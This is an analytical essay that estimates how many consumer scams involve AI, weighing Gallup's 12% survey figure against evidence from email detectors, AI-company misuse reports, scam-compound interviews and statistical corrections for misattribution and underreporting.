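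If Winters is right, the difficulty affects both kinds of error in Gallup's figure. An expert who can't recognise a synthetic voice can't correct victims who missed one or victims who wrongly blame AI.

Other statements that seem to support a higher figure concern how scams are counted, not whether AI is detected. Winters puts the true cost of scams at seven to 25 times reported losses, but this multiplier corrects for victims of all kinds of scams who don't report them, and can't be applied to the 12%. Raza notes that voice-clone fraud can be hidden in the statistics for business email compromise. That would happen even if the company and the police both knew about the clone, because the case is filed under a heading that doesn't mention AI. A better reporting form could fix that, but it wouldn't help anyone recognise a cloned voice.

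### When investigators can be fairly sure

The best-known case involved Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, as Ferraro recounts, the firm reported that criminals had tricked an employee on a video call using deepfakes of the chief financial officer and others. The employee sent them the equivalent of $25.6 million in fifteen transactions, supposedly for a secret project. According to Raza, everyone else on the call was synthetic.

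Neither Ferraro nor Raza explains how investigators established that the scammers used AI, but the circumstances made it much easier than in an ordinary phone scam. The company could identify the people being imitated and ask them whether they had been on the call. A mimic might copy one executive's voice, but it is hard to see how anyone could have copied several people's faces on video without AI. The size of the loss also gave the company and the police good reason to investigate.

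The FBI was also well placed to check the fake videos it described in July 2026, which showed a senior FBI leader urging victims to file complaints on a website that imitated IC3's. The bureau could examine the videos on the social media platform where they appeared and ask its own official whether they were genuine. David Amron could likewise say that he had never made the video advertising a cream in his name. When a caller poses as an unnamed bank employee, investigators have no video to examine and no real person to ask.

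Gallup's survey covered households, so Arup's loss would not have appeared in it. The cases where AI use is easiest to establish are therefore a poor guide to the ones behind the 12%.

### When nobody can confirm the clone

In 2023, an American mother named DeStefano answered a call and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then came on the line and demanded as much as $1 million. The deception ended within minutes, when she reached her daughter. *Can you trust your ears?* (2023), a story from the news agency AFP published in The Star, states without qualification that the voice was an AI clone. But the version published under the same title in The Vibes reports that the police were still investigating.

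DeStefano was "100%" convinced that she had heard her daughter, down to the way she cried. But the voice could have been a human impostor's, as in the Pennsylvania attorney's call from his "son".

An elderly resident of Norfolk County, Ontario, lost $9,150 to a scam. Police said only that AI was "potentially" being used to mimic family members, according to Global News' *‘Voice-changing’ AI potentially being used to mimic family in fraud cases*.

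Strangers sometimes dispute a victim's account. *No One Believes She Was Victim Of An AI Clone Scam*, a post on the fraud specialist's blog Frank on Fraud, describes a mother who warned others on social media about a call that she believed used an AI clone. A moderator of the Reddit forum r/Scams replied that neither her post nor earlier ones like it contained any evidence of machine-generated speech. The moderator added that phone compression makes many people sound alike and that strong emotion leads listeners to misidentify voices.

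These are good reasons for doubt, but they apply to phone calls in general and don't show that a human made this one. Another commenter argued that AI voices weren't yet good enough in real time, but a scammer who needs only a few seconds of sobbing can prepare the clip in advance and play it before taking over the call.

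## Evidence from the scammers' side: measuring AI use without asking victims

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that by April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam emails and 14% of business email compromise emails. Barracuda, which sells email security, worked with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. Neither estimate depends on what recipients noticed.

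The emails dated from February 2022 to April 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people almost certainly wrote the emails from the first nine months, and the share of those that a detector flags as AI-generated is its false-positive rate. The researchers then ran the detector on the later emails. The share of AI-generated emails rose steadily, much faster in spam than in business email compromise.

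Gallup could borrow this idea by asking people who lost money to a scam in 2015 whether AI was involved. Nearly every yes would be wrong, because scammers had hardly any AI tools then. People remember ten-year-old phone calls poorly, but their answers would give some idea of how readily victims blame AI.

### How far off the detector could be

Barracuda calls its false-positive rate reliable but does not give the number. If *p* is the true AI share, *s* the share of AI emails that the detector catches and *f* the share of human emails that it wrongly flags, then

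flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), and so *p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The table applies this to invented error rates, on the assumption that 51% and 14% are the shares that the detector flagged.

| Human emails wrongly flagged | AI emails caught | True AI share of spam | True AI share of business email compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 51% | 14% |
| 5% | 100% | 48% | 9% |
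| 1% | 70% | 72% | 19% |
| 5% | 70% | 71% | 14% |

Even if the detector were fairly inaccurate, the spam figure would still be near or above half. The other figure is less certain because humans wrote most of those emails, so even a low rate of false alarms could inflate it noticeably. The researchers used the most precise of three detectors and describe both figures as minimums. False alarms could have become more common since 2022 if people who use chatbots have begun to write like them, but that could hardly explain a rise to half of all spam.

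Emails counted as "AI-generated" may include those a scammer drafted and a chatbot only tidied, as well as those a chatbot wrote entirely. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and seldom to change their strategy. The AI emails were no more urgent in tone than the human ones. Some were reworded copies of each other, apparently because the senders were testing which version got past the filters.

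Barracuda has an interest in the result, and its article ends by recommending AI-based email protection. But its academic partners don't sell any, and a leading conference on internet measurement accepted the study. Barracuda also said that AI's use in advanced attacks "is at an earlier stage", which a company trying to frighten its customers would be unlikely to publicize. KnowBe4, another security company, gave a much higher figure in 2025, reporting that 82% of phishing emails involved AI language models. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, cites that figure without explaining how the company counted. The Columbia and Barracuda estimates deserve more weight because their method is known.

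### Why half of spam is not half of scams

Spam includes unwanted advertising as well as fraud, so the AI share of scam emails could be higher or lower than 51%. Winters nevertheless cited the figure to the Senate as evidence of an "explosion of AI-enabled scams". Business email compromise is always fraud, but it targets companies, and Gallup surveyed households. The similarity between its 14% AI share and Gallup's 12% is a coincidence.

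The researchers could also study only emails that Barracuda had detected. If AI helps emails get past filters, as Barracuda thinks likely, the share written with AI is higher among emails that reach an inbox than among those studied. April 2025 was early in the year Gallup asked about, and the share was still rising.

AI use is harder to measure in scams sent by text message. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit, states that the researchers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones or estimate how much AI had influenced them.

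### What AI companies can see

Companies that run chatbots can see what scammers type into them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) reports that in the previous three months the company disrupted scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One Cambodian group sent bulk text messages to US phone numbers, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts were chatting about investments. The scammers had written all the parts and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

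Here someone other than the victim established that the scammers used AI. Anyone who joined the group would have seen what looked like a lively discussion among strangers and had little reason to mention AI to Gallup. Some Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its answers, probably because readers associate them with AI.

Scammers use AI to make images as well as messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, Cambodia, whose members generated images of forged passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. None of these images counts as a deepfake. OpenAI concluded from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The messages mentioned people losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

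These reports give little idea of the total. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times more often than scammers used it for scams. Together, the two estimates imply at least several hundred thousand uses by scammers a month. OpenAI does not explain how it counted either kind of use, and a single romance scam could account for hundreds of uses. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting ChatGPT as a defence against fraud.

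Published cases are not a representative sample of misuse either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams and fraud. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable examples. An earlier Anthropic report (2025) included a romance scam bot and a service for creating synthetic identities, which make better case studies than routine uses such as correcting emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual prompting and an automated chatbot, a combination the report calls unusual.

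Each AI company sees only how its own product is used, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that the same people may use different models at different stages. Even if every AI company caught every scammer on its service, they couldn't work out AI's share of scams, because they can't see the scammers who don't use AI.

### Inside the scam compounds

People who have worked for scammers can describe which parts of the work involve AI and which don't. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Criminal syndicates hold trafficked workers in these compounds and force them to defraud people online. The compounds specialised in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks before steering them to a fake cryptocurrency investment.

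From late 2024 into 2025, the researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to make rough drafts sound more upper-class, translate messages into languages such as Spanish and Arabic, and draft replies based on the victim's previous messages. Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

The researchers found the 34 compound workers through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts rather than by random sampling, and several may have worked in the same place. If the sample had been random, its unanimous result would almost certainly mean that more than 90% of all such workers were using ChatGPT. Still, it is hard to attribute unanimity among 34 people to bad luck in the sampling, and trafficking survivors have no obvious reason to exaggerate how much their captors used a chatbot.

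Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes a 26-year-old Kenyan named Okindo, who went to Bangkok for a job and says kidnappers took him to KK Park, a guarded compound across the border. He worked in a room with hundreds of others, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages meant to trick Americans.

This is the best reason so far to think that AI involvement exceeds 12%. Investment scams made up 19% of the scams in Gallup's survey. If scammers used a chatbot in two-thirds of them and in no other scams, AI would have been involved in nearly 13% of all scams. However, we don't know how many of the investment scams came from compounds like these, and a domestic scammer who speaks good English has less need of ChatGPT.

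Gressel and colleagues heard of no compound that had automated a whole scam, even with daily use of AI. The main reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for direct access to the models. Workers hand the victim over to senior staff when it is time to take the money, and insiders consistently described that stage as too important to leave to AI.

Some call centres may have gone further. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, the head of the security company Pindrop, told AARP that his team had been eavesdropping on a West African scam call centre for years when, in 2024, AI voices replaced those of 12 employees the team had come to recognise. Pindrop could compare the same centre before and after the change, which no victim can do. But this is only one centre, and Pindrop benefits from worry about AI voices.

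### Deepfake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (October 2025) examines scam advertisements on the platforms of Meta, which also helped fund Gallup's survey. The project found 63 scam advertisers that had run more than 150,600 political advertisements and spent $49 million over their lifetimes. Some of the advertisements used deepfakes of politicians, including one in which Donald Trump appeared to promise every American $5,000. That advertisement cost no more than $3,000 to run and reached an estimated audience of over a million.

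The researchers could show that this video was fake because Trump had given the speech in public and his words in the advertisement did not match the transcript.

AARP's article reported that scammers paid the $49 million "to run deepfake videos", but that claim is not in the study. An account counted as a scam advertiser if it met at least two of five criteria, such as offering government benefits that fact-checkers had identified as fake or having many complaints from customers who said they were scammed. None of the five mentions AI. One of the biggest spenders, End The Wokeness, paid more than $2.3 million in 90 days. Its advertisements included one for a "free" hat that signed people up for a membership with monthly charges, a trick much older than AI.

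The study does not report how many advertisements contained a deepfake or how many people lost money. It could not have produced a representative share, because it covered only political advertisements from the biggest spenders. Meta's public library removes other kinds of advertisement when they finish running. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025), the press release for the study, criticises Meta for often acting only after scammers had spent large sums. The group wants Meta to police its advertisers, so it has reason to give deepfakes of the president more prominence than misleading offers of hats. Meta declined to answer the project's questions, but told the New York Times that it enforced its rules vigorously.

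### From attempts to losses

Scam emails and advertisements are attempts, and nearly all of them fail. Gallup counted only the scams that succeeded. AI's share of attempts can differ greatly from its share of successful scams. In a hypothetical example, scammers send a million messages, and AI writes half of them.

| What happens | Victims of AI messages | Victims of human messages | AI share of victims | AI share of money lost |
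|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds work equally well and take equal sums | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| AI writes crude bulk messages, while people write the targeted ones. Victims lose $500 to AI messages and $2,000 to human ones | 5 | 50 | 9% | 2% |
| AI makes messages three times as effective. Victims lose $2,000 to AI messages and $500 to human ones | 150 | 50 | 75% | 92% |

There is some evidence for each row. In an experiment with 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) found that 54% clicked the link in phishing emails written by AI, the same as for emails by human experts, which fits the first row. AI was less common in business email compromise than in spam, and business email compromise aims at larger sums, which fits the second row.

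*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* points towards the third row. The researchers had AI search the web for information about 7,700 people and write each of them a tailored email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or an AI had written the generic version. The personal detail, which AI supplies cheaply, made the difference, so a scammer who uses AI only to correct grammar shouldn't expect the same gain. A click also doesn't mean that the person would go on to send money.

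Gressel and colleagues tested something closer to a romance scam. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing that both were people. One was an AI program that made small typing errors, paused before replying and stayed offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed when the AI asked and 18% when the human did. Those percentages represent roughly ten people and four, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so a professional scammer might have done better.

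The volunteers are also a rare example of people who dealt with an AI without being warned that they might. Some briefly doubted that the AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. They lost no money, though, so the experiment doesn't measure how often scam victims recognize an AI.

Because a scam usually consists of many messages, AI can play a part in a high share of scams even if it writes a low share of messages. If each message had a 14% chance of being AI-written, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten messages came from AI would be 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or 78%. The true figure would be lower if, as is probably the case, a scammer who uses ChatGPT for one message tends to use it for the next.

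### Deepfakes and other uses of AI

Deepfakes seem to be much rarer than AI-written text, even in the compounds where both are common. Gressel and colleagues class the use of synthetic faces and voices as routine, which means that at least 75% of the 34 insiders reported it, but this doesn't measure the share of victims who encountered it. The calls are brief and rare, and scammers sometimes use a human stand-in instead of a deepfake, while the text messages go on every day for weeks.

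Scammers can buy tools for live deepfakes. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers that swaps the user's face for someone else's during video calls on WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams. The reporter tried it and saw his own face on another person's body. The article doesn't show how many scammers have bought such tools. In June 2025, halfway through the year that Gallup asked about, Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors, still spoke of attackers' widespread adoption of voice cloning as a future development in an interview with Shein (2025) for *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

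The broadest definition of AI involvement is also flawed, because it counts uses that have little to do with deceiving victims. According to OpenAI, a scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places, but it would be odd to call a scam AI-enabled for that reason. Translation is harder to classify because it can let a worker defraud someone whose language they don't speak, though older translation software could do that too, if less smoothly.

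Gallup's survey item combined "AI or a deepfake", so it covered both the common use of AI, writing messages, and the rare one, deepfakes. In a hypothetical case, 100 people lose money to the same scam compound. Its workers use ChatGPT to write to all 100, and 15 of the victims also receive a video call with a swapped face. If five victims recognise the false face and seven others suspect a chatbot, the survey records 12%. That is far below the true rate of AI involvement, which is 100%. It is close to the 15% who received a deepfake call, but only because it includes the seven people who suspected a chatbot.

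## Calculation: how far the true share could be from 12%

Calculating the true share of scams that involved AI from Gallup's 12% requires the survey's sensitivity (the share of AI scams that respondents attributed to AI) and its false-positive rate (the share of other scams that they attributed to AI). Gallup measured neither, so the rates below are invented, and the results are illustrations rather than estimates.

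### The correction

A yes can come from someone who noticed AI or from someone who imagined it. Adding the two groups together gives

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share).

Solved for the true share, this becomes

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is when the test misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. The correction for Barracuda's email detector was the same, except that software, rather than victims, did the detecting.

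If nobody blamed AI wrongly and victims noticed half of the AI scams, the true share would be 0.12 / 0.50, or 24%. If they noticed only a quarter, it would be 48%. If they noticed half but also wrongly blamed AI for 5% of the other scams, the true share would be (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or about 16%. If they wrongly blamed AI for 10% of the other scams, it would be only 5%.

| Sensitivity | True share with no false positives | With a false-positive rate of 2% | With 5% | With 10% |
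|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 43% | 35% | 13% |
| 50% | 24% | 21% | 16% | 5% |
| 75% | 16% | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| 100% | 12% | 10% | 7% | 2% |

The observed 12% is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate was the lower of the two, it was at most 12% and the sensitivity was at least 12%, but the true share could still be anything from 0% to 100%. Sampling error also grows, because the correction divides by the gap between the two rates. With a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the survey's range of roughly 9% to 15% becomes 9% to 22%.

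### When 12% is an overstatement

The 12% figure is exactly right if the number of AI scams that respondents missed equals the number of other scams they wrongly blamed on AI. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 scams involved AI and victims recognized its use in half of them. The survey would still count 120 AI scams only if victims of 60 of the other 880 scams wrongly blamed AI, a false-positive rate of 6.8%. At 50% sensitivity, 12% is therefore too low if the false-positive rate is below 6.8% and too high if it is above.

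For other values of sensitivity, the break-even point is

false-positive rate = (0.12 / 0.88) × (1 − sensitivity).

The 12% figure is too high only if more than a certain share of the victims of other scams wrongly say AI was used. That threshold rises as victims miss more AI scams, from 3.4% if they notice three-quarters of them to 10.2% if they notice a quarter.

A rate of 6.8% sounds low, but it would mean that half of the 57 or so people who said yes were wrong. The formula can also take this form:

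true share = 12% × (share of yes answers that are correct) / sensitivity.

The 12% figure is too low if the share of yes answers that are correct is larger than the share of AI scams that victims notice. For example, if victims noticed one in five AI scams and only a third of the yes answers were correct, the true share would still be 20%.

Both rates also depend on what counts as AI. In the earlier example of a scam compound, all 100 victims received ChatGPT messages and 15 of them also received a deepfake call. Five recognised the fake face, and seven others suspected a chatbot. If any use of AI counts, all 12 were right, so the sensitivity is 12% and the true share is 100%. If only deepfakes count, the sensitivity is 33% (five of 15), the false-positive rate is 8% (the seven who suspected a chatbot, out of the 85 who received no deepfake call), and the true share is 15%.

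Gallup asked about "AI or a deepfake", so the wide definition fits its figure better. Under that definition, 12% is more likely to be too low, for two reasons. Sensitivity is lower because victims can hardly notice AI-written text, and there are fewer false positives because a vague suspicion that "AI was in it somewhere" is more often correct.

### Why laboratory scores don't fit the formula

In tests by Barrington and colleagues, listeners recognised 60.8% of cloned voices and mistook 32.6% of real ones for AI. Putting both rates into the formula gives an impossible true share of minus 73%, because those listeners said "AI" far more readily than scam victims did.

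The listeners caught 60.8% of the clones partly because they were quick to call voices fake. Dividing 12% by 60.8% gives 20%, but this isn't justified because it assumes that victims detect AI as often as the listeners did while making no false accusations.

If we instead use the earlier estimates for listeners with the same ability but more caution in the formula, the true share depends entirely on how cautious the victims were.

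| False-positive rate | Sensitivity at the same ability | True share if the observed share is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 29% | 11% |
| 8% | 25% | 24% |
| 5% | 18% | 54% |
| 3% | 12% | 96% |

A change of two percentage points in the false-positive rate can more than double the calculated share, so knowing precisely how well people can hear the difference between real and AI-generated voices would narrow the range very little.

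### Why victims might blame AI wrongly

The case that 12% is too high depends on false attribution being common. There are good reasons to expect some, including news coverage that goes beyond the data. Novak (2026) pointed out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that the FTC's annual report on fraud against older adults, published in October 2026, contains no data on scams using AI. Yet Inland News Today, covering the same report in *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), told readers that the volume of scams had increased with the use of AI.

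AARP describes a woman named Brightwell who was certain she heard her daughter's voice. Her grandson checked a locator app and saw that his mother was at work in a hospital. Brightwell believes that scammers cloned the voice from audio in a Facebook post. If she had lost money and taken part in Gallup's survey, she would presumably have reported an AI scam, and nobody could have told whether her answer was correct or a false positive.

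The wish to save face and the prompt in Gallup's question may add to the number of false accusations.

Automated calls are another likely source of error. Scammers used recorded messages and phone menus long before generative AI, but victims may not distinguish these from AI, just as some of Bhatti and colleagues' listeners did not. Phone calls played a part in 45% of the scams in the survey. If that also holds for scams without AI, about 15% of the victims who received phone calls would have to make this mistake for it alone to produce a false-positive rate of 6.8%.

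Schemes that only pretend to use AI could contribute as much. Investment opportunities featured in 19% of the scams. If a third of these were advertised as "AI trading" but used no AI, and the victims answered yes because of the advertisement, these cases would make up about 6% of all scams and half of the yes answers. This mistake alone is unlikely to be that common, but it would add to the other kinds.

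### Why such mistakes may be rare

Many scams give the victim no reason to think of AI. In the survey, 17% of scams began with a purchase on a website. Someone who pays for shoes that never arrive can conclude that the shop was a fraud without wondering whether it used AI.

People also seldom bring up AI unprompted. Only 2.2% of the complaints to IC3 mentioned it, so at most 2.2% could have wrongly said it was involved. This doesn't show how many complainants would have wrongly said so if asked, as people were in the survey.

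Gallup also interviewed 20 victims or members of their households at length. None of those quoted in its report blames AI, not even the woman whose callers had "the perfect answer" to everything. At a rate of 12%, we would expect two or three of the 20 to answer yes to the survey question. But Gallup chose which quotations to publish, and 20 people are too few to prove much.

Respondents probably felt less need to save face in this survey than they would have in a conversation, because there was no interviewer and Gallup assured them that nobody would know how they had answered. But even in private, people can still want to feel that they weren't to blame.

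None of this evidence rules out a false-positive rate of 2% or 7%. At 50% sensitivity, the true share would be 21% if the false-positive rate were 2%, and just under 12% if it were 7%.

### Scaled-up losses to AI scams

The best-known attempt to scale up the figures for AI scams corrects a different error. The July update to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true cost of AI-enabled crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion. Losses from IC3 complaints that referred to AI came to $893 million, which the federation, an association of consumer groups, multiplied by 7.1.

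The multiplier comes from a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which only 14% of fraud victims had gone to the police. If reported losses are 14% of all losses, the total is the reported amount divided by 0.14, or about 7.1 times that amount.

The multiplier adds the losses of people who never complained, but it doesn't correct for people who complained without realising that the scammer had used AI. The federation's total of $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes includes their losses, but the $6.3 billion does not. The multiplier also doesn't remove the losses of complainants who wrongly blamed AI.

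Because the federation uses the same multiplier for every kind of crime, the AI share is 4.3% both before this adjustment ($893 million of the losses reported to IC3) and after it ($6.3 billion of $148.2 billion). The federation's calculation therefore cannot show whether a share such as Gallup's 12% is too low.

The Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", as if this came on top of the $148.2 billion. But IC3's total already includes the complaints that refer to AI, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion.

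Even as a correction for non-reporting, the figure depends heavily on which survey is used. The Consumer Federation of America's original March report lists several other reporting rates, and the table applies some of them to the $893 million.

| Survey | Share who reported | To whom | Implied losses to AI scams | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPX1031, a financial services company, 2024 | 43% | "Relevant authorities", in a broad sense | $2.1 billion | 4.3% |
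| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 26% | Law enforcement | $3.4 billion | 4.3% |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | 14% | Law enforcement | $6.3 billion | 4.3% |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | about 10% | Law enforcement | $8.9 billion | 4.3% |
| FTC surveys, latest from 2017 | 2.6% | Government agencies | $34 billion | 4.3% |

The Consumer Federation of America is too confident in calling its estimate a floor. It discounts Pew's reporting rate because Pew asked only people who had lost money, and they may report more often than other victims. But only people who lost money contribute to total losses, so Pew's rate may be the better match. Using it would cut the AI figure almost in half.

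The federation also acknowledges that 14% is a share of incidents, not of dollars. Gallup found that victims report large losses to federal agencies much more often than small ones, so the reported share of dollars lost is probably higher than the reported share of incidents, which would make the multiplier too large. But many people who go to the police never file a complaint with IC3, which would make it too small. In Gallup's survey, 18% of victims had contacted state or local police and only 7% had contacted federal law enforcement.

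Winters gave the Senate a range of seven to 25 times reported losses, which would put losses to AI scams at $6 billion to $22 billion.

The $6.3 billion estimate does not correct for whether complainants recognized that AI was used. If the complaints that mentioned AI covered only half of the money complainants lost to AI scams, the estimate would rise to $12.7 billion. If, in addition, half of the $893 million came from scams without AI, it would fall back to $6.3 billion.

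### How uncertain the better-known correction is

Researchers have studied non-reporting for much longer than whether victims recognise AI, yet their estimates still vary widely. According to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026), the FTC's October 2026 report estimates that fraud cost Americans aged 60 and over between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. Inland News Today gives the same range, but Novak gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion. Older adults reported losing about $3 billion, so the true total could be four to 40 times the reported amount.

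In its previous report to Congress, the FTC (2025) estimated unreported losses partly from a study of nine of its own law enforcement cases. The researchers had the names of affected customers from the case records and checked how many had complained. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases with average losses below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses.

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, but losses that large account for most of the money. Novak reports that in 2025, losses of more than $100,000 made up about $2.1 billion, or 70%, of what older adults reported losing. The true total for losses of this size would be $2.1 billion if everyone who had one complained, but about $31 billion if the complaints covered only 6.7% of the money. The FTC acknowledges that nobody understands underreporting of high losses well.

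Its matching method could still help estimate how far the true share is from 12%. Researchers could start from scams in which AI use is certain, such as conversations that an AI company has traced to a scam centre, then find the victims and ask them Gallup's question. The share who said yes would be the question's sensitivity for that kind of scam. Asking people about scams from 2015, as suggested earlier, would give a rough false-positive rate. Victims of one scam centre aren't typical of all victims, but even rough measurements would rule out much of the range from 0% to 100%.
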